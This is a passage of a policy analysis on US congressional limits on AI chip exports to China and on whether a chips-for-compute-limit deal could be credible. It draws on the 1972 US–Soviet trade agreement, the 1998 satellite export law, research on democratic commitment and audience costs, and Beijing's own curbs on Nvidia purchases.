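If the defence bill keeps to the usual timetable, the outgoing Congress, in which Republicans control both houses, will vote on it. From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Delaying the bill into the new year would help Nvidia little, because Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become speaker, also supports chip limits. The current speaker, Mike Johnson, said in November that a consensus on limiting exports was developing in Congress, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

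The Democrats could pass a resolution of disapproval without any Republican votes if they stayed united. To override a veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That looks possible because the January committee vote was nearly unanimous and the first sponsors of the House bill were all Republicans, but those members were voting for a general policy. It would be much harder for them to vote to cancel a particular deal that a Republican president had just signed with Xi, especially if China had accepted inspections in return.

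Chip restrictions are easier to enact as part of the annual defence bill (the NDAA) than on their own, because Trump could veto them only by vetoing the whole bill, including the military's pay rise. He vetoed the defence bill at the end of his first term, over other provisions, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. A future Congress that disliked a compute deal could cancel the deal's licences in the next year's NDAA. That is probably a greater risk for Beijing than a resolution against a single sale.

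The elections also change who runs the committees that would receive the notices. Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee. Before Huang testified to that committee on 3 December, she summed up the three bills as a policy of sending China neither chips nor the equipment to make them, and tagging every chip that leaves the country. She might judge a sale differently if China accepted a verified limit on its computing power in exchange, but she gave no sign of that in her summary.

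Once the ban is law, lifting it early would take a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, where opponents can block most bills that have fewer. With Democrats holding 56 Senate seats, a president of either party would need votes from the other party.

### The White House objections

The administration's best-known objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act came from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who replied "Correct" to a social media post calling the bill an assault on the president's authority. He also argues that China will build its own chips faster if it cannot buy American ones, and that America keeps more influence if Chinese AI depends on Nvidia. The bill would rule out that strategy for the strongest chips and slow it for the rest. Even so, as of July the administration had not publicly stated a position on the three bills.

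Some opponents also claim that the bill infringes on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam considers this argument weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and BIS has authority over exports only because Congress delegated it. Courts have never struck down the resolution procedure for arms sales, and Congress has banned some exports outright, including munitions for state sponsors of terrorism. Unlike the chip ban, though, the munitions ban lets a president grant a waiver after notifying Congress.

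The ban is easier for Trump to accept because he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells. It would constrain him only if he changed his mind, as he did on the H20. That possibility matters to Beijing because a compute deal would require him or his successor to sell the chips he now refuses to sell.

### When a law outlasts its reasons

Khawam mainly criticizes the ban because a statute stays in force through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. He would prefer to extend the arms-sales model to the strongest chips, with notices and informal holds but no emergency waiver, so that a president could quietly withdraw a proposed sale if Congress objected. He argues that the arms-sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets a process rather than an outcome.

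Congress is writing the ban on the assumption that China would use Blackwells in an unlimited build-up of compute. If China accepted a verified limit on its compute, much of that danger would go, but the ban would remain until Congress repealed it or BIS used its power to redefine the chips it covers. BIS would also have to find that the change did no harm to national security, and officials might be reluctant to sign that finding even if inspectors were reporting full compliance.

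Congress did something similar in 1998, when it used the defence bill to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets. A former congressman who voted for this writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He expects the chip bills to similarly help Huawei, which he says shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

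The satellite case is better evidence that such laws last than that the chip bills would fail. Congress did not let the president move commercial satellites back to the civilian export list until the defence act for fiscal 2013, more than fourteen years after the original law, and even then it kept the ban on sending them to China. But European companies could build satellites without American components, whereas chip factories everywhere still depend on American technology. Some of Huawei's growth also came in months when Washington was willing to license the H200 and Beijing was holding back purchases, so the controls cannot fully explain it.

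## How Congress undid the 1972 US–Soviet trade agreement

The chip bills would limit what a president could offer China in the future, whereas in the 1970s Congress changed the terms of a trade agreement that a president had already signed with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government then rejected what remained of it. Many of the documents are now public, including the Soviet ambassador's notes, so it is fairly clear what each side had done by then and what it objected to.

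### The bargain of October 1972

On 18 October 1972, five months after President Nixon met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow, their governments announced a trade agreement and a settlement of Soviet debts from the Second World War. In the trade agreement, the United States promised most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, which meant charging the same tariffs on Soviet goods as on goods from most other trading partners. Goods from most communist countries faced much higher tariffs. According to *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974), a Senate Finance Committee staff paper, a bottle of Stolichnaya vodka sold in America would have cost about $6.50 with MFN treatment instead of $8.50.

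The debt came from lend-lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its wartime allies. The Soviet Union had received $11.1 billion in aid, and Washington sought payment only for civilian goods left over at the end of the war. Talks had broken down in 1952, with the Americans asking for $800 million and the Soviets offering $300 million. In 1972 Moscow agreed to pay at least $722 million by 2001. Only $48 million of this, due in three instalments ending in July 1975, was unconditional. The other $674 million would fall due only if Congress granted MFN.

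The tariff promise was the only part of the trade agreement that needed approval from Congress, and Nixon asked for the authority to carry it out in April 1973. He could offer credit without a new law, and on the day the agreement was signed he authorized the Export-Import Bank, a government bank that finances purchases of American goods, to lend to the Soviet Union. By the end of February 1974 the bank had approved loans of $248.5 million. Credit was useful to Moscow because in 1973 it bought $1.19 billion of American goods, largely grain, and sold the United States only $214 million.

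### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

Many Soviet citizens, most of them Jews, wanted to emigrate, but the Soviet authorities obstructed them and for a time taxed those who left. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio wrote an amendment to Nixon's trade bill in response. The amendment barred any communist country that refused its citizens the right to emigrate, or charged them more than a nominal sum to leave, from receiving MFN tariffs (unless it already had them), US government credits or a new commercial agreement. The House adopted it in December 1973.

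The 1972 agreement contained no condition on emigration. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger preferred to raise the issue privately, and he spent much of 1974 looking for a compromise with Jackson. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing that December, he said Soviet leaders had told him that everyone who wished to leave could do so except people with security clearances, that the authorities would not harass applicants, and that the emigration tax would remain suspended (*Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974*, 1974). He said that the Soviets regarded these as explanations of their own law and had never committed to a number of emigrants.

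Kissinger's early drafts were deliberately vague about where this information came from, using euphemisms such as "we have reason to believe", as he told President Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Jackson wanted explicit assurances. On 18 October 1974 the two men exchanged letters. Kissinger's letter set out the Soviet explanations. Jackson's letter, which the White House (1974) released that day, added his own "further understandings and interpretations", including a benchmark of 60,000 emigrants a year, nearly twice the number in 1973. Jackson called the benchmark "a minimum standard of initial compliance", according to *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*.

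Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote in a letter to Kissinger that the exchange had created a "distorted impression". He added that his government had given no assurances and expected the United States to lift its trade restrictions unconditionally. The letter stayed private until the Soviet news agency TASS published it on 18 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*.

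Congress went ahead anyway. The compromise allowed the president to waive the amendment for 18 months, after which he would need extensions, which Congress could refuse. To use the waiver, he had to report that he had "received assurances" about a country's future emigration practices. Kissinger had warned the committee that Moscow would immediately repudiate any claim of a formal agreement on emigration, but the law now required him and Ford to make nearly that claim in public.

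### The ceiling on credits

A separate bill renewed the Export-Import Bank's authority to lend. Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois added a provision that capped new credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, which the president could not exceed without congressional approval. The $300 million figure appears in both Soviet and American accounts.

The ceiling allowed an average of $75 million a year. The bank had been lending the Soviet Union about $180 million a year, and by February 1974 it had further Soviet applications for $221 million, nearly three-quarters of the entire new allowance. JTA's *U.S. Says Detente Not Over* reported that Moscow had expected credits of up to $8 billion.

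Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had breakfast with Kissinger on the day TASS published Gromyko's letter. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974), he complained that the Soviet Union would be worse off than in 1972, when it could at least borrow without special conditions. He called $75 million a year "next to nothing" and objected to new restrictions on oil and gas projects. Kissinger asked whether the bill really singled out the Soviet Union, telephoned an aide to check, and shouted at the aide for not warning him. Kissinger then told Ford, with two days left in the congressional session, that the administration had concentrated on Jackson and neglected the credit bill.

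They discussed a veto, but Ford signed both bills in early January 1975. Kissinger later explained that the credit bill financed American exports to the whole world, and Ford would not give that up over the bill's limit on credit to the Soviet Union.

### Why Moscow refused

The Soviet reply arrived on 10 January, and Kissinger announced it four days later. According to *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975), Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement into force because the new law contradicted the unconditional promise of 1972 and interfered in Soviet domestic affairs. Moscow would also repudiate any American statement about assurances on emigration. In addition, the waiver lasted 18 months and the trade agreement three years, so Washington would have had to add a warning that its promise might lapse halfway through.

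Jackson and Vanik blamed the credit ceiling, not their own amendment, for the agreement's collapse. In JTA's *Jackson Disappointment Over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development Led to*, Vanik says that Soviet leaders seemed to have expected "a cornucopia of credit". Both men had an interest in this explanation, but other evidence supports it. Kissinger, who had opposed the amendment, called the ceiling "undoubtedly" an important factor. Moscow also kept Gromyko's letter private for more than seven weeks and published it only when the credit bill was about to pass. If the emigration terms alone had been intolerable, Moscow could have objected publicly in October.

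The best evidence against the view that Moscow cared only about credit comes from the day after the announcement. In Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States* (1975), Kissinger says that Jackson had sent an aide to suggest raising the ceiling to $1 billion over four years, or $250 million a year, which was more than the bank had been lending before. Kissinger had answered that this might not be enough if the other conditions stayed, and Dobrynin confirmed it. Dobrynin had good reason to sound firm, since he was writing for superiors who had just publicly rejected the law, and nobody tested him with a formal offer. Still, if Moscow had cared only about credit, he would probably have shown more interest.

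The ceiling was probably the deciding factor, though not the only one. According to Kissinger, the Soviet leaders had weighed everything they stood to gain against the intrusion into their affairs. Billions in credit might have made the emigration terms bearable, but $75 million a year was not enough. By refusing the terms, Moscow gave up even that, because Jackson–Vanik barred all new government credits without a waiver.

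Ford did not try very hard to save the agreement. When Kissinger told him of the Soviet note on 11 January, he also said that Senator Jacob Javits wanted a month to try for a ceiling of a billion dollars. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records Ford's reply as "I don't think we should." Ford thought the Soviet refusal was a good way to highlight the administration's problem with Congress. Four days later Vice President Nelson Rockefeller told Dobrynin that he unofficially welcomed the Soviet decision, partly for the same reason. This should worry a government that relies on a president's reputation to keep him to his word, because a president who loses a deal to Congress can blame Congress, and may find that dispute more useful than the deal.

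### Emigration before and after

Kissinger told the Senate that emigration had risen from 400 people in 1968 to about 33,500 in 1973, then fallen by about 40 percent in 1974. The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group, kept a slightly different count that covered only Jewish emigrants. The table rounds the group's figures to the nearest thousand.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Trade relations |
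|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 32,000 | Trade agreement signed |
| 1973 | 35,000 | House adopts Jackson–Vanik |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Exchange of letters; Congress passes both bills |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow refuses the agreement |
| 1976 | 14,000 | No MFN |
| 1977 | 17,000 | No MFN |
| 1978 | 29,000 | No MFN |
| 1979 | 51,000 | No MFN |

JTA's *Kissinger Congress Approval of Trade Act Ex-Im Bank Law Showed It Didnt* reports Kissinger's later claim that openly linking emigration to trade had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration". But most of the decline came in 1974, before Moscow refused the agreement, and at the time he said he could only speculate about the cause. By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger also advised the Soviets in January 1975 not to increase emigration for the moment, because an increase would encourage opponents of détente, the policy of easing tensions. The emigration figures don't support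 Jackson's position either. Emigration came closest to his benchmark in 1979, when Moscow had no MFN status and was hoping for an arms treaty, and it collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. It seems to have followed US–Soviet relations more than the tariff law.

Moscow never received the lower tariffs promised in 1972 on terms it would accept. The two governments concluded a new trade agreement in June 1990, and Congress approved it in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. The White House's *Agreement on Trade Relations Between the United States and Russia* (1992) transferred the 1990 agreement to Russia. Congress did not exempt Russia from Jackson–Vanik until 2012, long after Russians could emigrate freely.

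### Comparing 1972 with a chip deal

| | The 1972 bargain | Chips for a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Nixon, who had left office before Congress voted on the final bill | A president whose successors would have to keep the promise for years |
| What needed Congress | Tariffs; not credits, until Congress capped them | Nothing today; the strongest chips, if the pending ban passes |
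| What the other side had already done | Paid about $36 million of $722 million; suspended the emigration tax | Declared its chips and admitted inspectors, if it went first |
| Conditions added afterwards | Emigration, an 18-month term, a credit ceiling | Unknown; Congress could choose any of its disputes with Beijing |

Moscow had paid only about 5 percent of the debt settlement by January 1975, and the refusal released it from nearly all the rest. Exchanging chips for inspections in stages would give China some of the same protection, but China could not take back what inspectors had already learned.

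The 1972 agreement differs most from a promise on chips in the role of Congress. Nixon needed Congress to act to keep his tariff promise, whereas BIS can license H200 sales unless Congress stops it. Either chamber could also have vetoed the 1972 agreement on its own within 90 legislative days. The Supreme Court ruled out such one-house vetoes in 1983, so Congress would find it harder to block a chip sale. If the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban becomes law, however, a promise to allow Blackwell sales would depend on Congress, as Nixon's tariff promise did.

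The Export-Import Bank credits are a closer parallel to chip licences, because the executive granted them on its own authority. The bank lent for about two years, with interruptions, before Congress capped the credits. In March 1974 it suspended new Soviet loans after Congress's auditors concluded that the president had to approve each one separately, and it resumed lending after the attorney general disagreed. Both sides seem to have hurried to complete loans before Congress could stop them. More than half of the $248.5 million in credits came in the eleven weeks after the House voted to bar such loans. Chinese buyers who expect Congress to end their licences have the same reason to take delivery early.

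Congress also had little to fear from Soviet retaliation. American trade with the Soviet Union was small, and the debt payments that lapsed were worth about $24 million a year. China could withhold rare earths, so Congress would risk much more by voting to cancel a chip deal.

In 1980 China accepted MFN under the kind of temporary Jackson–Vanik waiver that Moscow had refused. Presidents renewed the waiver every year, even after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, until Congress made the status permanent from 2002. Congress passed two bills in 1992 to attach further conditions, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed both and the Senate failed to override him. So relief can survive more than twenty annual reviews, at least when presidents of both parties want it and a large volume of trade depends on it. Nvidia supports chip sales to China, but they have much less bipartisan support.

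### The satellite reversal of 1998

The satellite law of 1998 is a better test of relief that the executive grants alone. The State Department licensed commercial communications satellites as munitions until 1996, when President Clinton finished moving them to the Commerce Department's more permissive controls. He did this by regulation, as BIS did with the H200. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed, and engineers from American satellite companies took part in a review of the failure. In 1998, reports about the advice they gave during that review turned Congress against the policy.

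The law, which Khawam cites as a precedent for the chip ban, returned export control of the satellites to the State Department in March 1999, less than three years after Clinton's decision. Because the United States had barred arms sales to China since 1989, the change most affected Chinese customers and launches.

An allegation about American companies, somewhat like the one in the Megaspeed affair, ended Clinton's relaxation. The relaxation had not been part of a bargain with Beijing, and China had not broken any promise made in return. Clinton objected to the provision reversing it but signed the defence bill that contained it, as Ford had signed the bank bill that capped lending to the Soviet Union.

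## Whether democracies keep international promises better

Many political scientists think democracies keep international promises better than other governments do, although Congress undid a trade agreement with Moscow in the 1970s and reversed a president's decision on satellites in 1998. If those scholars are right, Beijing has some reason to trust an American offer to relax chip controls even if it distrusts the president who makes it, because voters, Congress and the courts would hold him and his successors to it.

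The argument that democracies keep international promises better has three parts. Voters punish leaders who break their word, so leaders avoid breaking it. Governments need the consent of legislatures, and sometimes courts, to change course, so they cannot easily reverse a promise those bodies have accepted. Democratic politics happens largely in public, so a foreign government can see a reversal coming and prepare for it. Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) draws on all three claims and adds that a democracy's constitution usually outlasts the leader who signed the agreement.

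### The record of alliances

Researchers have mostly tested whether democracies keep international promises better by studying military alliances, because a treaty records what each ally promised and a war shows whether it kept that promise. Early studies concluded that states joined their allies' wars only about 25 percent of the time. But *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) pointed out that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances, and an ally that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover has broken no promise.

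Brett Ashley Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states had kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. Democracies broke their commitments less often than other states, but major powers broke theirs more often than minor ones, and the United States is both. It also had almost no alliances in that period, so her figures contain little direct evidence about American promises.

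In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that elections keep bringing in governments that answer to different voters from those who wanted the alliance. In data on conflicts between states, they found that democratic allies were less likely than others to come to a partner's aid. Nieman and Gibler argued in 2023 that a country's surroundings matter more than its regime type. After accounting for how threatened each country was, they found that democracies were about as reliable as other regimes.

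A chip deal would have to survive a change of president, so research on new leaders is more relevant than research on wars. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They found that nondemocracies were more likely to end an alliance early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. They found no similar pattern in democracies.

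Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the test to votes at the United Nations, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were steadier than other states on alliances, UN votes and sanctions. They were not steadier on trade, where a new leader with different supporters made policy change more likely in democracies and other states alike.

Chip controls are partly trade policy and partly something like a sanction, and neither result helps Beijing much. If relief from the controls behaves like trade policy, it is likely to change when a president with different supporters takes office. If it behaves like sanctions, the steadiness that Leeds and Mattes found would tend to preserve the controls, which two presidents have now maintained, rather than an exception to them.

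Most of the reversals since January 2025, including the H20 ban and its lifting, also happened within one presidency, so studies that look for change when leaders change would miss them. Leeds told Rice University's *New Rice book* that Trump's first-term changes in foreign policy and Britain's exit from the European Union "may be exceptions" to the historical pattern. She added that it would be interesting to see whether the pattern holds over the next century, but Chinese officials deciding whether to admit inspectors need an answer sooner.

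### Whether voters punish a broken promise

The claim about voters comes largely from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a test of endurance between two leaders, each of whom can fight, back down or escalate at any point. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, meaning political damage at home that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders who were bluffing would not let these costs build up, so the other side can learn something about a leader's intentions from his public threats if he answers to voters. Later researchers applied the idea to agreements, reasoning that voters would also punish a leader who broke a treaty.

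Michael Tomz used a survey to test whether the public disapproves of leaders who back down. He told some Americans that a president had threatened to defend a country from invasion and then done nothing, and others that the president had stayed out from the start. The first group was about 16 percent more likely to disapprove of the president. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz ran a similar experiment and found a difference of about 22 percent. In another survey, Tomz found that people were 17 percent more likely to oppose an embargo on Burma if they read that it would violate international law.

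Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked whether people who disapprove when a leader breaks a promise object to the broken promise or to the policy. In May and June 2012 he gave respondents a hypothetical decision about whether to put up trade barriers, with arguments on both sides. Some were told that the barriers would break an international agreement, and this significantly lowered approval across the whole sample. But only people without an opinion on trade reacted much to the broken agreement. Those who favoured protection or free trade mostly judged the decision by whether it matched their own view. In a follow-up survey, the risk of foreign retaliation and respect for the rule of law mattered more to people than the leader's inconsistency.

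In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state, focusing on the Suez crisis, the Iran hostage crisis, the war between China and India, and the Cuban missile crisis. They deliberately chose cases that should have favoured Fearon's theory and found hardly any evidence for it. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and the public cared more about the policy than about consistency. Britain's leaders backed down over Suez, for example, and voters didn't punish them for the empty threat. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

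Snyder and Borghard studied threats, not promises, but a similar case could arise with chips. If a president promised to sell advanced chips to a rival, most voters disliked the sales, and a later president stopped them, their findings suggest that voters would do little to punish the later president for the inconsistency.

A president who broke a promise to relax chip controls would also have good excuses. Levendusky and Horowitz found that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when a president can point to new information that justified backing down. This is easy with export controls, because BIS can cite a risk of military use and keep the intelligence secret. Trump cannot run for a third term, and Snyder and Borghard note that a leader who is about to leave office may not care about being punished.

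Some experiments give a more hopeful answer. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports that Americans supported emissions controls much more strongly in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement, even though each country's target under it is voluntary. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that criticism from foreign countries also raised support for complying. A signed compute deal might make some Americans more willing to keep selling chips. But these respondents were answering a questionnaire, and Trump won the 2024 election after withdrawing from the Paris agreement in his first term and promising to do so again.

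### What Americans think about selling chips to China

Four surveys come close to the question, but none asked about a broken promise or a deal in which China accepts a limit. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) asked about technology controls in general. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reported an Ipsos poll for NPR and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Two advocacy groups published the others, the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026) and AIPI's *Export Control Toplines* (2026).

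| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, April 2025 | Restricting China's access to critical technologies | 40% approve, 17% disapprove, 44% neither |
| Montanaro | 1,025 adults, March 2026 | Banning sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | About 70% in favour |
| American Compass | 1,000 Americans, May 2026 | Which AI chips to sell to China | 58% none, 33% only less advanced ones, 9% the most advanced |
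| AIPI | 1,023 likely voters, June 2026 | The AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% support, 13% oppose, 21% not sure |

American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and its question offered no "not sure" option. That probably explains part of the gap between its 58 percent and Verasight's 40 percent. AIPI described the AI OVERWATCH Act only as strengthening congressional oversight of exports and didn't mention the ban on Blackwell chips, so its result is weak evidence of support for the ban. Still, in all four polls, more people favoured restrictions than opposed them. In the American Compass survey, only 12 percent of Democrats wanted to sell China the most advanced chips.

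Chaudoin found that voters without an opinion on a policy are the most likely to object to a broken promise. Verasight's survey suggests there are many such voters, but they would have to hear about the broken promise first. Only 42 percent of people in the Ipsos poll followed news of US–China relations even somewhat closely. If people who follow that news were as likely to be undecided as everyone else, about 18 percent of adults would be both undecided and following it (0.44 × 0.42). The real share is probably smaller, because people who follow the news tend to have opinions. If a broken promise moved that 18 percent as much as the legal argument moved Tomz's respondents, disapproval of the president's decision would rise by about three points. A president could easily offset that by gaining approval from people who never wanted the sales.

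Voters might react more strongly if they felt the consequences. In the Ipsos poll, 62 percent opposed significantly reducing trade with China, and American Compass found that 66 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal for closer economic cooperation, while 12 percent wanted a hard line. If Beijing answered a withdrawal of chips by cutting off rare earths and car factories stopped, the president would have to defend the shutdown. This fits Chaudoin's finding that people care more about retaliation than about consistency. The punishment would then come from China's ability to retaliate, which does not depend on the United States holding elections.

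### Promises that are hard to make and hard to break

A veto point is any stage at which a person or body can block a policy change. In 1993, Peter Cowhey compared the United States with Japan and argued that America's divided government makes its commitments more credible, because no single office can easily abandon them. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that agreements last better when legislatures help make them, because members then raise their objections before the government signs rather than while it is trying to comply.

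Requiring more approvals makes a deal harder to reach but also harder to end, as an invented example shows. Suppose a deal needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, and each has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all three agree is about 34 percent, compared with 70 percent if one official could approve the deal alone. In any later year, each has a 30 percent chance of wanting to end the deal. If ending it also takes all three, the yearly risk is about 3 percent. If one official can end it, the risk is 30 percent, which is more than the 22 percent that China could accept in the earlier model. In practice the three would tend to agree with each other, so the differences would be smaller.

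When the US relaxes chip controls by licence, the decision passes through almost none of these stages, because BIS can grant and withdraw licences on its own. The American system of divided powers therefore gives such relief very little extra protection.

The pending chip bills would protect the ban on Blackwells by statute, but not H200 licences. By Cowhey and Martin's argument, Beijing would then have good reason to believe that the ban will last, but no more reason than before to believe that relief will.

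Veto points have helped protect China's permanent normal trade status, but not the low tariffs it was meant to preserve. Nobody has managed to repeal the status since it took effect in 2002, although American Compass argues for doing so. But since 2018 presidents have steeply raised tariffs on Chinese goods under other laws, which the statute did not restrict. A statute allowing H200 sales would have the same weakness if it did not cover rented computing, spare parts or the lists of barred companies.

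### How much a foreign government can see

The claim about openness is the most convincing of the three where Congress is concerned. Chinese officials could read the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, a year before it was close to becoming law. They can also see that the leaders of both parties want limits on chip exports. Snyder and Borghard cite research by Kenneth Schultz which found that democratic leaders seldom commit to a threat unless the opposition party supports it, so a foreign government can treat agreement between the parties as a sign that a threat is serious. The same reasoning makes a promise of relief less credible, because a president who offered one would have little support from either party.

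BIS works much less openly than Congress. It stopped H20 sales with a private letter to Nvidia, and foreign buyers learned of it only when the company told investors. Outsiders saw the May figures for H200 approvals only when Mast published them in November. An observer in Beijing who can follow a bill for a year may therefore get no warning of a BIS letter.

### Audiences in China

Authoritarian leaders can face audience costs too. Jessica Chen Weiss examined this in China in a 2013 article and in her book *Powerful Patriots* (2014), using interviews and detailed histories of nationalist protests. These protests are risky for the Communist Party because crowds denouncing a foreign government may turn against their own, and larger crowds are harder to disperse. When the party allows protests, foreign governments can infer that backing down would be politically damaging for it. When it stops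 them, it signals that it wants to settle.

In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government allowed large demonstrations outside American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, Beijing kept students from protesting, and the two governments settled the matter within weeks. Weiss reads the 1999 decision as a sign of resolve and the 2001 decision as a sign that Beijing wanted to protect the relationship.

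Weiss's mechanism makes China's threats more believable, but it does much less for a promise to stay under a compute limit. Chinese nationalists would be more likely to object to foreign inspectors than to their government quietly exceeding the limit, which they might never hear about. The American public poses a similar problem because it mostly prefers restrictions to sales. In both countries, public opinion is therefore more likely to support a threat than the concession that would go with it.

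### How Beijing reads American politics

Audience costs and veto points can reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials believe in them. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments see audience costs as the theory expects. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more unified than it is, and to attribute its actions to its character rather than to the pressures on it. If so, Beijing would take the software letters of May 2025 as evidence of Washington's intentions, even if one office had sent them without much thought for the trade talks.

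Authoritarian governments don't always make this mistake. In December 1974 the Soviet ambassador understood the effect of the credit ceiling before Kissinger did. Chinese commentary in November 2026 was divided. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, saw separate American agencies at work, while the trade scholar Cui Fan saw a single American aim of keeping the lead in technology. If Cui is right, Beijing should expect Washington to withdraw relief once that relief threatens the American lead, whereas if Zhou is right, a promise from one agency is reliable only if the others are willing to respect it.

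After the midterm elections, Yun Sun, director of the China programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that she did not expect China's assessment of the United States to "undergo major changes". She said Congress could complicate the administration's policy through hearings and investigations, but Trump's preferences and White House decisions would still carry weight. She thought Beijing would face more uncertainty, though "that uncertainty is not unlimited". Sun was speaking about China policy in general. VOA listed Taiwan, trade, Chinese investment and human rights as issues on which Congress might press the administration. It did not list chips, although House leaders were already moving towards writing chip limits into the defence bill that month.

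Sun's view suggests that Beijing had allowed for American volatility before the elections, and that the results would not much raise its estimate of the risk of revocation. It also suggests that Chinese officials give more weight to who is president than to the balance of Congress. If so, the date that matters most to them is January 2029, when Trump leaves office. A compute deal signed early in 2027 would have only two years under the president who made it.

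## What Beijing's own restrictions on US chips show

Beijing, as well as Washington, affects how many American chips reach China. Since July 2025, Chinese officials have discouraged, delayed or capped purchases of chips that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell. A deal that trades chips for a compute limit assumes that Beijing wants the chips. If it wants only a few, a more credible American promise would be worth less than the earlier calculation implied.

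### What Chinese officials did

| Date | What Washington had allowed | What Chinese officials did | Agency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | H20 sales to resume | Summoned Nvidia over the chip's security | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Published |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales to resume | Told companies to avoid the H20 or stop ordering it | CAC, with two other agencies | Press reports |
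| September 2025 | Sales of the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia made to fit US limits | Told companies to stop testing it and cancel orders | CAC | Press report |
| November 2025 | Nothing new | Told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips | Not named | Press report |
| January 2026 | H200 sales, announced in December | Asked some companies to halt H200 orders | Not named | Press report |
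| By March 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Approved some purchases if the buyer also took Chinese chips | Not named | Press reports |
| July 2026 | Licences for nearly 880,000 chips | Offered companies limited purchases for training models | Not named | Press report |
| August 2026 | The same licences | Let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent | Not named | Press report |

The summons is the only step in the table that a Chinese agency announced. The CAC, China's internet regulator, issued it 17 days after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives the CAC's statement in English. The CAC cited laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and required Nvidia to explain "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to control a chip from outside. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned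 that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely.

The CAC could cite American politicians' proposals in support of its concerns. In May Representative Bill Foster had proposed making Nvidia build tracking into its chips to catch smugglers, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). A report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), mentioned such calls. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), said in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that summoning a company over security was in line with international practice. Geopolitechs notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and this one did not ban anyone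 from buying H20s.

The instructions that affected purchases were private, and reporters learned of them from unnamed people. Notebookcheck describes "window guidance", unpublished advice that Chinese regulators give companies. Officials had taken offence at Lutnick's 15 July remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Within a week, by this account, the CAC told companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to halt new H20 orders. It worked with MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. If those dates are right, the order to stop buying came at least a week before the public questions about backdoors.

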